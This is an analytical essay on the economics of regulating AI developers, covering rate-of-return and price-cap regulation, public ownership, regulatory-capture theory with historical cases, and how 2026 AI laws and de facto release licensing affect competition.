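The usual formula rewards a different kind of waste. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a regulated company uses too much capital if its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital, which is the return investors require. The company earns the difference on every dollar in its rate base:

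extra profit = (allowed return − cost of capital) × rate base

Suppose a developer needs a cluster of chips for five years. It can rent the cluster for $1 billion a year or buy it for $4.2 billion, with the same power bill either way. The regulator allows it a 10 percent return, and its investors require 8 percent. If it buys the chips, it depreciates them evenly over the five years. The totals below are simple sums over that period.

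| | Rent | Buy |
|---|---|---|
| Rent or depreciation | $5.00bn | $4.20bn |
| Return that investors require | – | $1.01bn |
| True cost | $5.00bn | $5.21bn |
| Extra profit | – | $0.25bn |
| What customers pay | $5.00bn | $5.46bn |

Renting is cheaper by $210 million, but buying earns the company an extra $250 million, so it buys. It also has little to gain from software that gets more tokens out of each chip, because it would then need fewer chips and earn less. This weak incentive to improve software would be a serious loss for AI, because better software has been one of the main causes of falling costs. A commission can disallow the cost of wasteful purchases only if it recognizes them.

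This bias matters only if regulators allow too high a return, and evidence suggests they do. In recent years American commissions have typically let electric utilities earn between 9 and 10 percent on shareholders' money. A utility funded half by equity earning 9.7 percent and half by debt at 5 percent has an overall return of 7.35 percent. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2022) compared four decades of such decisions with returns in financial markets and estimated that utilities' allowed return on equity was 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points too high, which cost customers $2 billion to $20 billion a year. It also found that raising the return by one percentage point increased new investment by about 5 percent, as Averch and Johnson's theory predicts.

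The estimates vary so much because nobody can observe the return that shareholders require. For a power company, regulators can at least look at a century of steady demand, but they would have much less evidence for an AI developer whose product might be obsolete in four months.

### Price caps

Britain tried to avoid these problems when it privatized British Telecom in 1984. The regulator let the company's average price rise by inflation minus a fixed percentage, called X, instead of approving its costs each year. If X is 3 percent and inflation is 5 percent, prices may rise by 2 percent. The company keeps whatever it saves until the regulator resets the cap, usually after several years, so it has no reason to buy equipment it doesn't need.

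The regulator has to predict how fast costs will fall. For AI, a small error in that prediction soon becomes a large one. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $8 to supply, inflation is zero, and the regulator requires the price to fall by 30 percent a year. The table shows the result after three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Price | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.43 | $5.83 | −70% |
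| 30% | $3.43 | $2.74 | 20% |
| 50% | $3.43 | $1.00 | 71% |

Approving costs one case at a time has a similar problem. An American rate case often takes most of a year. If an AI company's costs halve every year, they fall by about 40 percent during a nine-month case, so the approved prices would already be out of date when they took effect.

Quality is even harder to regulate. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it, but an AI developer under a price cap could switch customers to a smaller model or let its answers grow longer. It could also release a slightly different model as a new product that the cap doesn't cover. A regulator could instead cap the price of a given level of quality, using an index like the OECD's, but developers would then have even more reason to train their models for the tests behind the index.

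Price regulation would work best for a model whose quality and costs are stable. By then, open-weight models can usually do the same work, and competition between hosts already keeps the price low. Customers are more likely to need protection when they buy the newest models, which are harder to regulate. Hourly rental of a particular type of chip may be the best candidate for price regulation, because quality is easy to measure and only a few large companies sell it.

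### Would it stop investment and innovation?

The most common objection to price control is that investors won't fund risky projects if regulators take away the rewards. Suppose a new model costs $100 million and has a 50 percent chance of failing completely. For investors to earn 10 percent on average, a successful model has to pay them $220 million. If a commission counts only the successful model and allows a 10 percent return on its cost, investors get $110 million from a success and $55 million on average, so they don't invest.

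Utilities avoid this problem by asking the commission to approve large projects in advance. Once the commission approves a project, customers generally pay for it even if it turns out badly. An AI commission would therefore have to decide which training runs were worth trying, and the public would pay for the failures.

McNish thinks narrowly targeted regulation would harm innovation less than critics claim. Electricity has been a regulated monopoly for more than a century, and other companies have invented many products that use it. The old telephone monopoly also produced important inventions. But those examples show that people can innovate on top of a stable service. In AI, much of the value still comes from improving the models themselves, which is where a commission would have the most trouble. Lawrence also attributes the regular upgrades of phone networks to competition between them,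 not to rules that made them share equipment.

In 2024, Narechania and Sitaraman disagreed with critics who say AI changes too quickly for any regulation. They argued that applications were changing quickly but the structure of the industry was fairly stable, and that waiting would give the leading companies time to entrench themselves. Two years later, their claim about stability looks right for chips and cloud computing, where the same companies still dominate, but less so for models, since Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI and Chinese developers have come within months of both.

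### What utility law leaves out

Cohen's *Public Utility for What?* argues that even successful utility regulation would miss some of the worst problems with AI. Utility law makes sure that people can get electricity at a fair price, but it traditionally lets the company decide whether to generate it from coal or sunlight. Power companies used to cheap fuel and a protected market later resisted cleaner energy.

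Cohen sees the same gap in AI. Models make up facts and produce antisocial content partly because developers train them on data from online platforms designed to hold people's attention and collect information about them. Giving everyone equal access to such a model doesn't improve the data it was trained on. She also warns against expanding access to computing without asking whether AI should depend so heavily on huge data centers.

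This is a reason to add other laws. Cohen wants them too, and calls proposals for wider access to computing "surely good ideas". Environmental law already works alongside utility law for power plants. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes similar rules for data centers, which would require companies to match the power they use with new clean energy and pay host communities a minimum amount per megawatt-hour. Such rules would raise the cost of AI somewhat, and under traditional price regulation customers would pay the increase.

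### Public ownership

Governments can also supply AI themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public option for cloud computing that would compete with private companies. They expect this competition to keep private prices down and the public service efficient. They cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's garbage collection became more productive after private collectors began to compete with it.

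A small public option would do little to lower private prices, however. Suppose private companies rent out 1,000 units of computing at $10 each, and the government offers 50 units at $6. The cheap units sell out immediately, and everyone else still pays $10. To limit the private price, the government needs enough spare capacity to serve customers who leave the private companies. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that a public service that rents its computers from the big cloud companies could strengthen those companies.

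They also suggest cooperatives, which are companies owned by their customers. For example, a group of universities could jointly own a research cloud. If it charged its members too much, the profit would go back to them, so it might not need a commission to set its prices.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). The stock would go into a fund that pays for public programs and direct payments to Americans. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion. At a 4 percent return, it would earn $280 billion a year, or about $800 per person.

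Such a fund would change who keeps the gains from AI without making AI cheaper, and it would earn more if the companies charged more. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a strong reason never to let these companies fail. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Both could be right. A government that owned half of OpenAI would probably hesitate to approve a rule that helped new competitors, even if the profits went to schools.

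Full nationalization would let the government set prices directly. It could sell AI at cost, but it would also have to fund the next models and decide how much risk to take. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization mainly because he thinks a few untrustworthy owners shouldn't control a technology that could kill people on a large scale.

The government would also have to pay the owners. Sanders's estimate implies that the companies are worth almost $14 trillion in total, about two years of federal spending. Much of that value comes from the high profits investors expect. If the government paid the full market price, it would be paying for those profits in advance, and taxpayers would absorb the loss if it then sold AI at cost.

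## How can regulation come to protect the companies it regulates?

American electric companies campaigned for the commissions that now set their prices. That is hard to explain if regulation exists only to protect customers from powerful companies. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out several reasons a company might want to be regulated, and historians have tested some of them using old prices and accounts.

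### What an industry wants from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He started from the state's power to force people to do things, which companies lack. An industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need, and in return it may ask for subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, or fixed prices.

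Stigler thought most industries would rather have the government limit entry than give them cash. Suppose the government pays five companies $500 million a year, or $100 million each. If the money attracts five more companies, each gets only $50 million. A rule that keeps newcomers out doesn't have this problem.

Voters rarely stop such rules, because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $5 each and earns ten companies $40 million each. The public loses $500 million and the companies gain $400 million. Few people would spend a day studying a rule to save $5, but each company could spend $10 million on lobbying and still gain $30 million.

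Stigler's best evidence is the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Limits were stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances, because trucks competed with them most there. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors explained half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Concern about road damage can't explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

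His other statistical test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results. More than half of the estimates were not statistically significant. A ProMarket essay accuses Stigler of overclaiming, and his own data support the criticism. They show that industries sometimes get the rules they want, but not that this happens "as a rule", as he claimed.

The largest companies don't always gain the most from regulation, because small companies also have votes and sympathetic legislators. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 percent.

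### Why the regulated price may stop short of monopoly

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, developed Stigler's idea in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a regulator wants political support from both companies and customers, so neither side gets everything it wants.

Suppose customers buy 20 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $5 to supply. A monopolist would charge $12.50. If a regulator cuts that price by $1, customers gain $8 while the company loses only $1 of profit, because it sells more units. The regulator can therefore please customers with little loss to the company. At the competitive price of $5, a $1 increase would give the company $14 and cost customers $14.50. The regulator will allow that increase if a dollar of profit brings it somewhat more support than a dollar saved by customers, which is likely when companies are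 better organized than customers.

Let w be the political weight of a dollar of profit compared with a dollar for customers. The regulator keeps raising the price until the support it gains from the company equals the support it loses from customers:

w × (25 − 2P) = 20 − P

| Weight of a dollar of profit (w) | Regulated price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $10.00 |
| 5 | $11.67 |
| Only profit counts | $12.50 |

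The same regulator can help one industry and hurt another. A regulator with a weight of 2 raises a competitive industry's price from $5 to $10 and its profit from $0 to $50. It lowers a monopolist's price from $12.50 to $10 and its profit from $56.25 to $50. Companies in a price war therefore have much more reason to ask for regulation than a secure monopolist does.

Peltzman's version also more easily explains cases in which customers win, because the weight w can change. That flexibility makes it harder to test, since almost any price between the two extremes fits some value of w. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence of how well each side was organized.

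### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a costly rule even if the rule doesn't ban competitors or fix prices. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) considered a large company facing many small competitors. The large company gains from a measure that raises everyone's costs if the market price rises by more than the company's own average cost does.

Suppose a new product standard adds $1 to the small companies' cost of making one more unit but only 20 cents to the large company's average cost. The small companies produce less, and the price rises by 60 cents. The large company earns 40 cents more on every unit. If customers had many alternatives, so the price could rise by only 10 cents, the large company would lose 10 cents per unit and have no reason to support the standard.

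Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the large company to lose money first, and the company gains even if its competitors survive. Salop and Scheffman mention an industry-wide wage agreement, at issue in the *Pennington* antitrust case, that raised costs more for small companies that relied on labor than for large ones that relied on machines.

Compliance with safety or reporting rules is often a fixed cost, meaning a company pays the same amount each year however much it sells. Suppose a rule costs every company $20 million a year, and each had a 10 percent profit margin before the rule.

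| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as share of revenue | Profit after compliance |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | 0.04% | $4.98bn |
| $1bn | 2% | $80m |
| $200m | 10% | $0 |
| $100m | 20% | −$10m |

In effect, the rule sets a minimum size of $200 million in revenue. A smaller company can survive only if it earns a higher margin or its investors cover its losses until it grows.

A fixed cost doesn't make the next unit more expensive to supply, so it raises prices only if companies leave the market or never enter. If weaker competition let the largest company charge 0.1 percent more, it would collect an extra $50 million a year, two and a half times what it pays to comply. Losing a startup with $100 million in revenue probably wouldn't let the largest company raise its prices today. It gains mainly from the absence of companies that would have become serious competitors, and nobody can observe those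 companies.

The government could instead charge each company 0.04 percent of revenue, which would cost the startup $40,000. That works for funding an inspection agency, but not for the inspections themselves if testing a small company's product costs as much as testing a large one's. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two real examples of this problem: American drug approval is much easier for established companies to afford, and many small banks closed under the Dodd-Frank rules that followed the financial crisis.

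### Moral allies and borrowed expertise

An industry has a better chance of getting the rule it wants if someone else asks for it on principle. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut. The two groups never have to meet, and politicians can give the Baptists' reasons for a vote that also pleases the bootleggers.

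The details of a rule may show which group had more influence. Bootleggers benefit from a law that stops bars from selling alcohol but would be ruined by one that stopped people from drinking it. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed.

He also found that officials often choose expensive rules for their own reasons. Regulators required chemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. A uniform rule is easier to enforce and leaves officials fewer decisions to get wrong. A wasteful rule alone is therefore poor evidence that an industry has captured its regulator.

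Companies can also influence a regulator by knowing more than it does. Suppose a utility asks a commission to approve a $1 billion power plant. The commission can check the engineering only with its own experts or the company's figures. If the decision is worth $100 million to the company, the company can spend $10 million on lawyers and accountants, while a customer who stands to lose $20 won't hire anyone. Commissioners may accept the company's view in good faith because they rarely hear a well-prepared case against it.

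Officials who hope to work for the industry later also have a reason to treat it gently. But Yandle suggests that an agency's lawyers and economists will bring more cases against companies if doing so raises their later earnings, since companies under investigation want to hire people who know how investigations are run. So we can't tell from an official's move into industry whether their decisions favored it.

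### Electricity companies that asked for regulation

In the 1890s American cities often let several electric companies compete for the same customers. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago Edison, proposed to the industry's national association that companies accept publicly controlled prices in return for protected territories. This became the usual regulatory bargain. He argued that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor" (quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*), so protection would make capital cheaper and eventually lower the price of electricity.

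According to *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996), most of Insull's colleagues disliked the idea of state regulation. He won them over by warning that cities would otherwise take over their companies. The association endorsed state regulation in 1907. The National Civic Federation, a group of business, labor and academic leaders, did the same that year in a study Insull helped direct. John Commons, an economist who had worked with him on the study, drafted Wisconsin's law the same year, and other states copied it. By 1915, 33 states had commissions with authority over electricity.

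Insull had good reason to want protection, because in 1907 about 45 companies had the legal right to serve Chicago. Bradley, who headed a free-market research institute, considers the campaign business opportunism. The campaign shows that companies wanted state regulation, but they might have wanted it even if Insull was right that customers would benefit too.

*Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (Jarrell, 1978) compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with states that waited longer. *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (Geddes, 1992) reports that, before regulation, the early states had 45 percent lower prices and 30 percent lower profits, after adjustment for differences in cost and demand. If regulation was meant to restrain monopolies, the states with the highest prices should have acted first. Once adopted, regulation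 was associated with a 25 percent increase in prices and a 40 percent increase in profits.

The price increase is probably relative to other states. The average American price fell by 41 percent between 1902 and 1917, and later researchers say Jarrell found that prices fell more slowly under regulation. For example, if a price would have fallen from 2 cents to 1.6 cents without regulation, regulation that made it 25 percent higher would leave it at 2 cents.

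Some of the 25 percent may also be due to states with unusually low prices moving back toward the average. This would probably have happened anyway, for instance because companies that sold too cheaply went bankrupt or merged.

### Was it capture or a better contract?

Later researchers offered an explanation in which state regulation might have benefited customers. A company can't use its power plant anywhere else, so once the plant is built, the city can threaten to license a competitor or cut the company's rates unless it pays bribes. Suppose a plant costs $10 million to build. Its owner would keep running it as long as revenue covered coal and wages, so a corrupt council could take nearly everything the company needs to recover the $10 million. Investors who expect this won't fund the plant. A state commission might treat them more predictably, and customers could then get enough electricity,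 though at somewhat higher prices.

The evidence for this account is mixed:

- Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used companies' bond data from 1910 to 1919. State regulation lowered borrowing costs, as Insull had predicted, but only slightly. Companies in regulated states also produced more electricity, which is awkward for the capture theory.
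- Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found that states adopted regulation sooner if they had capacity shortages and if few homes had electricity. That suggests a response to customers' needs. But states with strong manufacturing and coal industries also moved sooner, so interest groups probably mattered.
- Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, concluded that the pattern of adoption fits the protection of investment from corruption better than the creation of monopoly profits.

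Both theories are consistent with higher prices, so Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract*, tested them on capacity instead. If regulation reassured investors, companies should have built more capacity, whereas if it let them act as monopolists, they should have sold less electricity and built less. Lyon and Wilson used census data for every fifth year from 1902 to 1937. In states without state regulation, private companies' capacity grew by an average of about 120 percent every five years. Regulation reduced that growth by an estimated 46 percentage points. By a related estimate, the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity in 1937 without regulation.

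This is the best evidence for capture, but it isn't conclusive. The 46-point estimate is only weakly significant, and it shrinks to 6 points, which could easily be chance, if the calculation doesn't allow for lasting differences between states. The finding of lower investment also conflicts with the higher output that Hausman and Neufeld found, although the two studies cover different years. Lyon and Wilson suggest that some of the research could be reconciled if states adopted regulation to attract investment and then failed to get it.

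Whatever control the companies had didn't last. Fuel and construction costs jumped in the 1970s, and customers organized to oppose higher bills. Commissions began to refuse rate increases that Geddes thinks were justified by costs. By 1981 utilities' return on shareholders' money was almost 4 percentage points below the interest rate on their new debt. This fits Peltzman's theory better than Stigler's, because customers gained influence once they had enough at stake.

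### Airlines under and outside federal control

Airlines provide a cleaner comparison, because regulated and unregulated routes existed at the same time. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation. But the board had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state.

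In 1974 a passenger could fly the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco for about $19, while the 339-mile flight from Chicago to Minneapolis cost about $39. A Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy publicized such comparisons in 1975. California's mild weather and heavy traffic explained part of the gap, but Southwest Airlines also charged much less for flights within Texas than regulated airlines charged for similar distances elsewhere.

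The high fares did not make airlines especially profitable. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed by adding flights and serving better meals, and their planes flew roughly half empty. If a flight with 100 seats costs $5,000 to run, the airline has to charge each passenger $50 to cover its costs when the plane is full and $100 when it is half full. So regulation that protects companies can hurt customers a lot without enriching the owners much.

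Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones objected. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under continued regulation. An industry that controlled its regulator should have been able to prevent this. Yandle argues that deregulation happened because rising fuel prices, new aircraft and population shifts had made the old system less valuable to the companies, while research had made its cost more visible to the public. He also credits individuals such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the board and helped to dismantle it.

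### A privacy law that helped Google

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites, most of which used outside companies for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17 percent. Websites tended to keep Google and drop smaller companies, perhaps because they trusted a large company to comply.

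The number of suppliers returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, so the initial effect overstates the lasting one. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found larger changes in Google's app store, where about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been useless or intrusive, in which case removing them was part of the regulation's purpose. But the researchers concluded that some of the apps that were never launched would have succeeded.

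Google and other technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, so Google's larger share doesn't mean that it wanted the law. A company can gain market share from a rule and still lose revenue. If its share rises from 50 to 55 percent but the market shrinks by 20 percent, its revenue falls by 12 percent.

### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, think people allege capture far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argue that an accuser should give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it.

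By this standard, the GDPR isn't a case of capture, because it had a real public purpose and the companies that gained market share had opposed it. Early electricity regulation clearly meets the requirement of intent, as Insull's speeches and committees show. It is harder to prove that state regulation served the public worse than corrupt city governments did. Texas's truck limits come closer to meeting all three requirements, because no plausible public purpose depends on how many railroad stations a truck serves.

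The standard may be too strict in practice. Companies rarely record their intentions as openly as Insull did, and a company can honestly believe that a rule protects the public while knowing that it hurts competitors. But a looser standard would count nearly every safety rule as capture, because established companies can almost always comply more easily than new ones.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has distorted a rule that still does more good than harm, so repealing it would be a mistake.

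Stigler's theory is mainly about industries that want more regulation, but many industries spend money to get less. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. A company may persuade legislators to reject a rule, delay it for years, or give the agency too little money to enforce it. The remedy is then a stronger rule or a better-funded regulator, the opposite of what Stigler's readers usually recommend.

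An established company can benefit from demanding rules for newcomers and lenient supervision for itself, and both can occur in the same industry. The cost of certifying airliners protects Boeing and Airbus from newcomers. American regulators also let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators concluded that this delegation had created conflicts of interest.

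### A checklist for a proposed or existing rule

1. What harm does the rule prevent, and does anyone outside the industry have evidence of that harm?
2. Would a cheaper or narrower rule prevent about as much of it?
3. Do the costs depend on how dangerous a product is, or mostly on whether its maker is new or small? Exemptions for existing products deserve particular suspicion.
4. What did companies ask for, and how did the text or its enforcement change afterward? Successive drafts are better evidence than public statements of support.
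5. How did entry, prices and quality change compared with similar markets that had no such rule? Profits alone can mislead, as the half-empty planes did.
6. If the rule keeps competitors out, what limits the prices of the companies inside?
7. Can the regulator check the companies' figures without their help, and has it ever made a decision that cost them a lot of money?
8. Which rules did the industry manage to block, delay or weaken?

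A rule that has bad effects on costs, entry and prices may be an honest mistake, and officials should fix it whoever wrote it. Calling it capture also requires evidence that companies influenced its content or enforcement.

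## Do current AI rules keep competitors out?

The main AI laws in the United States and Europe don't limit what developers may charge, so if one kept rivals out, the companies already in the market could raise their prices freely. The laws differ in who they apply to, how much it costs to comply, and whether a developer needs permission before releasing a model.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the heaviest duties | Permission before release? |
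|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500m in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same | No, but they must file a statement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | No |
| EU AI Act | Has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 | Developers of models above a computing threshold | No |
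| US pre-release framework | Voluntary on paper | Developers of models with strong hacking abilities | Sometimes, in practice |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Developers of advanced models | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | The government could block a release |

### How a revenue threshold spares newcomers

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must all publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report how they assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more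 than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The first three companies in this table are invented.

| Company | Has trained a model above the threshold? | Revenue with affiliates | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that builds an app on Claude | No | $2bn | None |
| New frontier lab | Yes | $50m | Short reports and incident reports |
| New frontier lab controlled by a large company | Yes | $20bn | All |
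| Anthropic | Yes | $4.6bn in 2025 | All |

If the heavier duties cost $10 million a year, they would take at most 2 percent of any company's revenue, because companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt. Without that threshold, a new lab with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on the duties.

The computing threshold spares most startups. Performing 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, at $2 an hour and typical efficiency, and a company with that budget can afford to write a short report. But Tech Policy Press points out that computing power is a poor measure of danger. More efficient training lets a developer build a capable model below the threshold, and a little extra training can change what a model can do. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, so small companies could lose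 their exemption.

Sparing newcomers the stricter rules weakens safety protections. A lab that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing has only the lighter duties, even if its model is as dangerous as Anthropic's. California's legislators evidently accepted this. In their findings, they stated that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that those companies may one day need rules too.

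New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original law defined large developers by computing power and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic took in $1 million, the new maximum for a first violation, about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law doesn't cover companies that only host other developers' models or build on them, so it places no requirements on the many firms that just sell access to open-weight models.

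The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains something like an entry permit. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers details such as the company's owners and contacts, and no official has to agree that the model is safe. How much each developer pays depends on how the state calculates the shares. If the office costs $20 million a year and eight companies split it equally, each pays $2.5 million, which is 0.5 percent of revenue for the smallest of them and almost nothing for Anthropic. If the state split the cost by revenue instead, every company would pay the same percentage.

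Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the same law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1 percent of that revenue.

A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, also uses the $500 million threshold, according to ArcaMax, but would override state laws. This would mainly save money for large developers, because the state laws already exempt small companies from most duties. The usual argument for a single national rule, that small companies can't afford to comply with many different ones, is therefore weak here.

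### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, whatever their revenue, to document how the models work, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

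At the H100 price above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so a startup without revenue can have duties in Europe that California reserves for companies with $500 million in revenue. Fines under the European act can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small company risks a larger share of its revenue than a big one. The act excuses open-weight developers from much of the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk, so the open models most able to compete with the leaders don't benefit.

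Of the rules in force, the EU's AI Act looks most likely to discourage a newcomer, although a careful developer would test its models and protect them from theft anyway. Companies' reactions to the act don't divide neatly by size. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the much smaller French developer Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with it, while Meta refused. The EU could not fine companies under the act until August 2026, so there has been little time to see an effect.

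### Permission in all but name

The US government's approach to model releases changed within two weeks in June 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress.

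On June 12 the Commerce Department instead used its power over exports to require Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

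Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the government overreacted to a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and it lifted the export controls by July 1, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon sells competing models, which gives it a possible motive to hurt Anthropic, but it also owns part of Anthropic and earns money from hosting Claude, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

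Then, on June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models can hardly refuse a government request. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the order of events supports its description.

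The companies this system regulates don't seem to have designed it. Its first targets were the two leading developers, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry was so unsettled that some in it missed Biden-style regulation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

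The greater danger to competition is favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor his family has invested in. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, also fears that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool. It would rather build on the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily allowed since 2024. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Anthropic shutdown arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed limits.

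Secrecy makes favoritism harder to detect. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has been allowed to read it. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, has sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). An established developer can ask its government contacts what the rules are, while a newcomer planning a $140 million training run may not know whom to ask.

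### Why waiting costs newcomers more

Suppose an established lab and a new one each rent $50 million of computing a month, and each has to wait two months for permission to sell a new model. The established lab uses its chips to keep selling its previous model while it waits. The new lab has no earlier model to sell, so it spends $100 million before it earns anything. If competitors usually catch up within four months, the new lab also loses half the time in which it could have charged a high price.

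Approval could be harder still for open-weight developers. The government shut off Anthropic's models within hours, so it can approve a hosted model on incomplete evidence and change its mind later. Nobody can recall published weights, so a cautious regulator would want much stronger proof of safety before allowing their release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality, which a developer can't apply to a model that people download. Holding back open models also lets the leading companies charge more.

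Nobody can recall weights after release, which is also a serious argument for checking them before release. A narrower rule might provide most of the safety with less harm to competition if it required approval only for open models more dangerous than those people can already download. Most open models trail the frontier by months and would pass quickly. The government may have trouble imposing even this rule. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

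### What Congress might add

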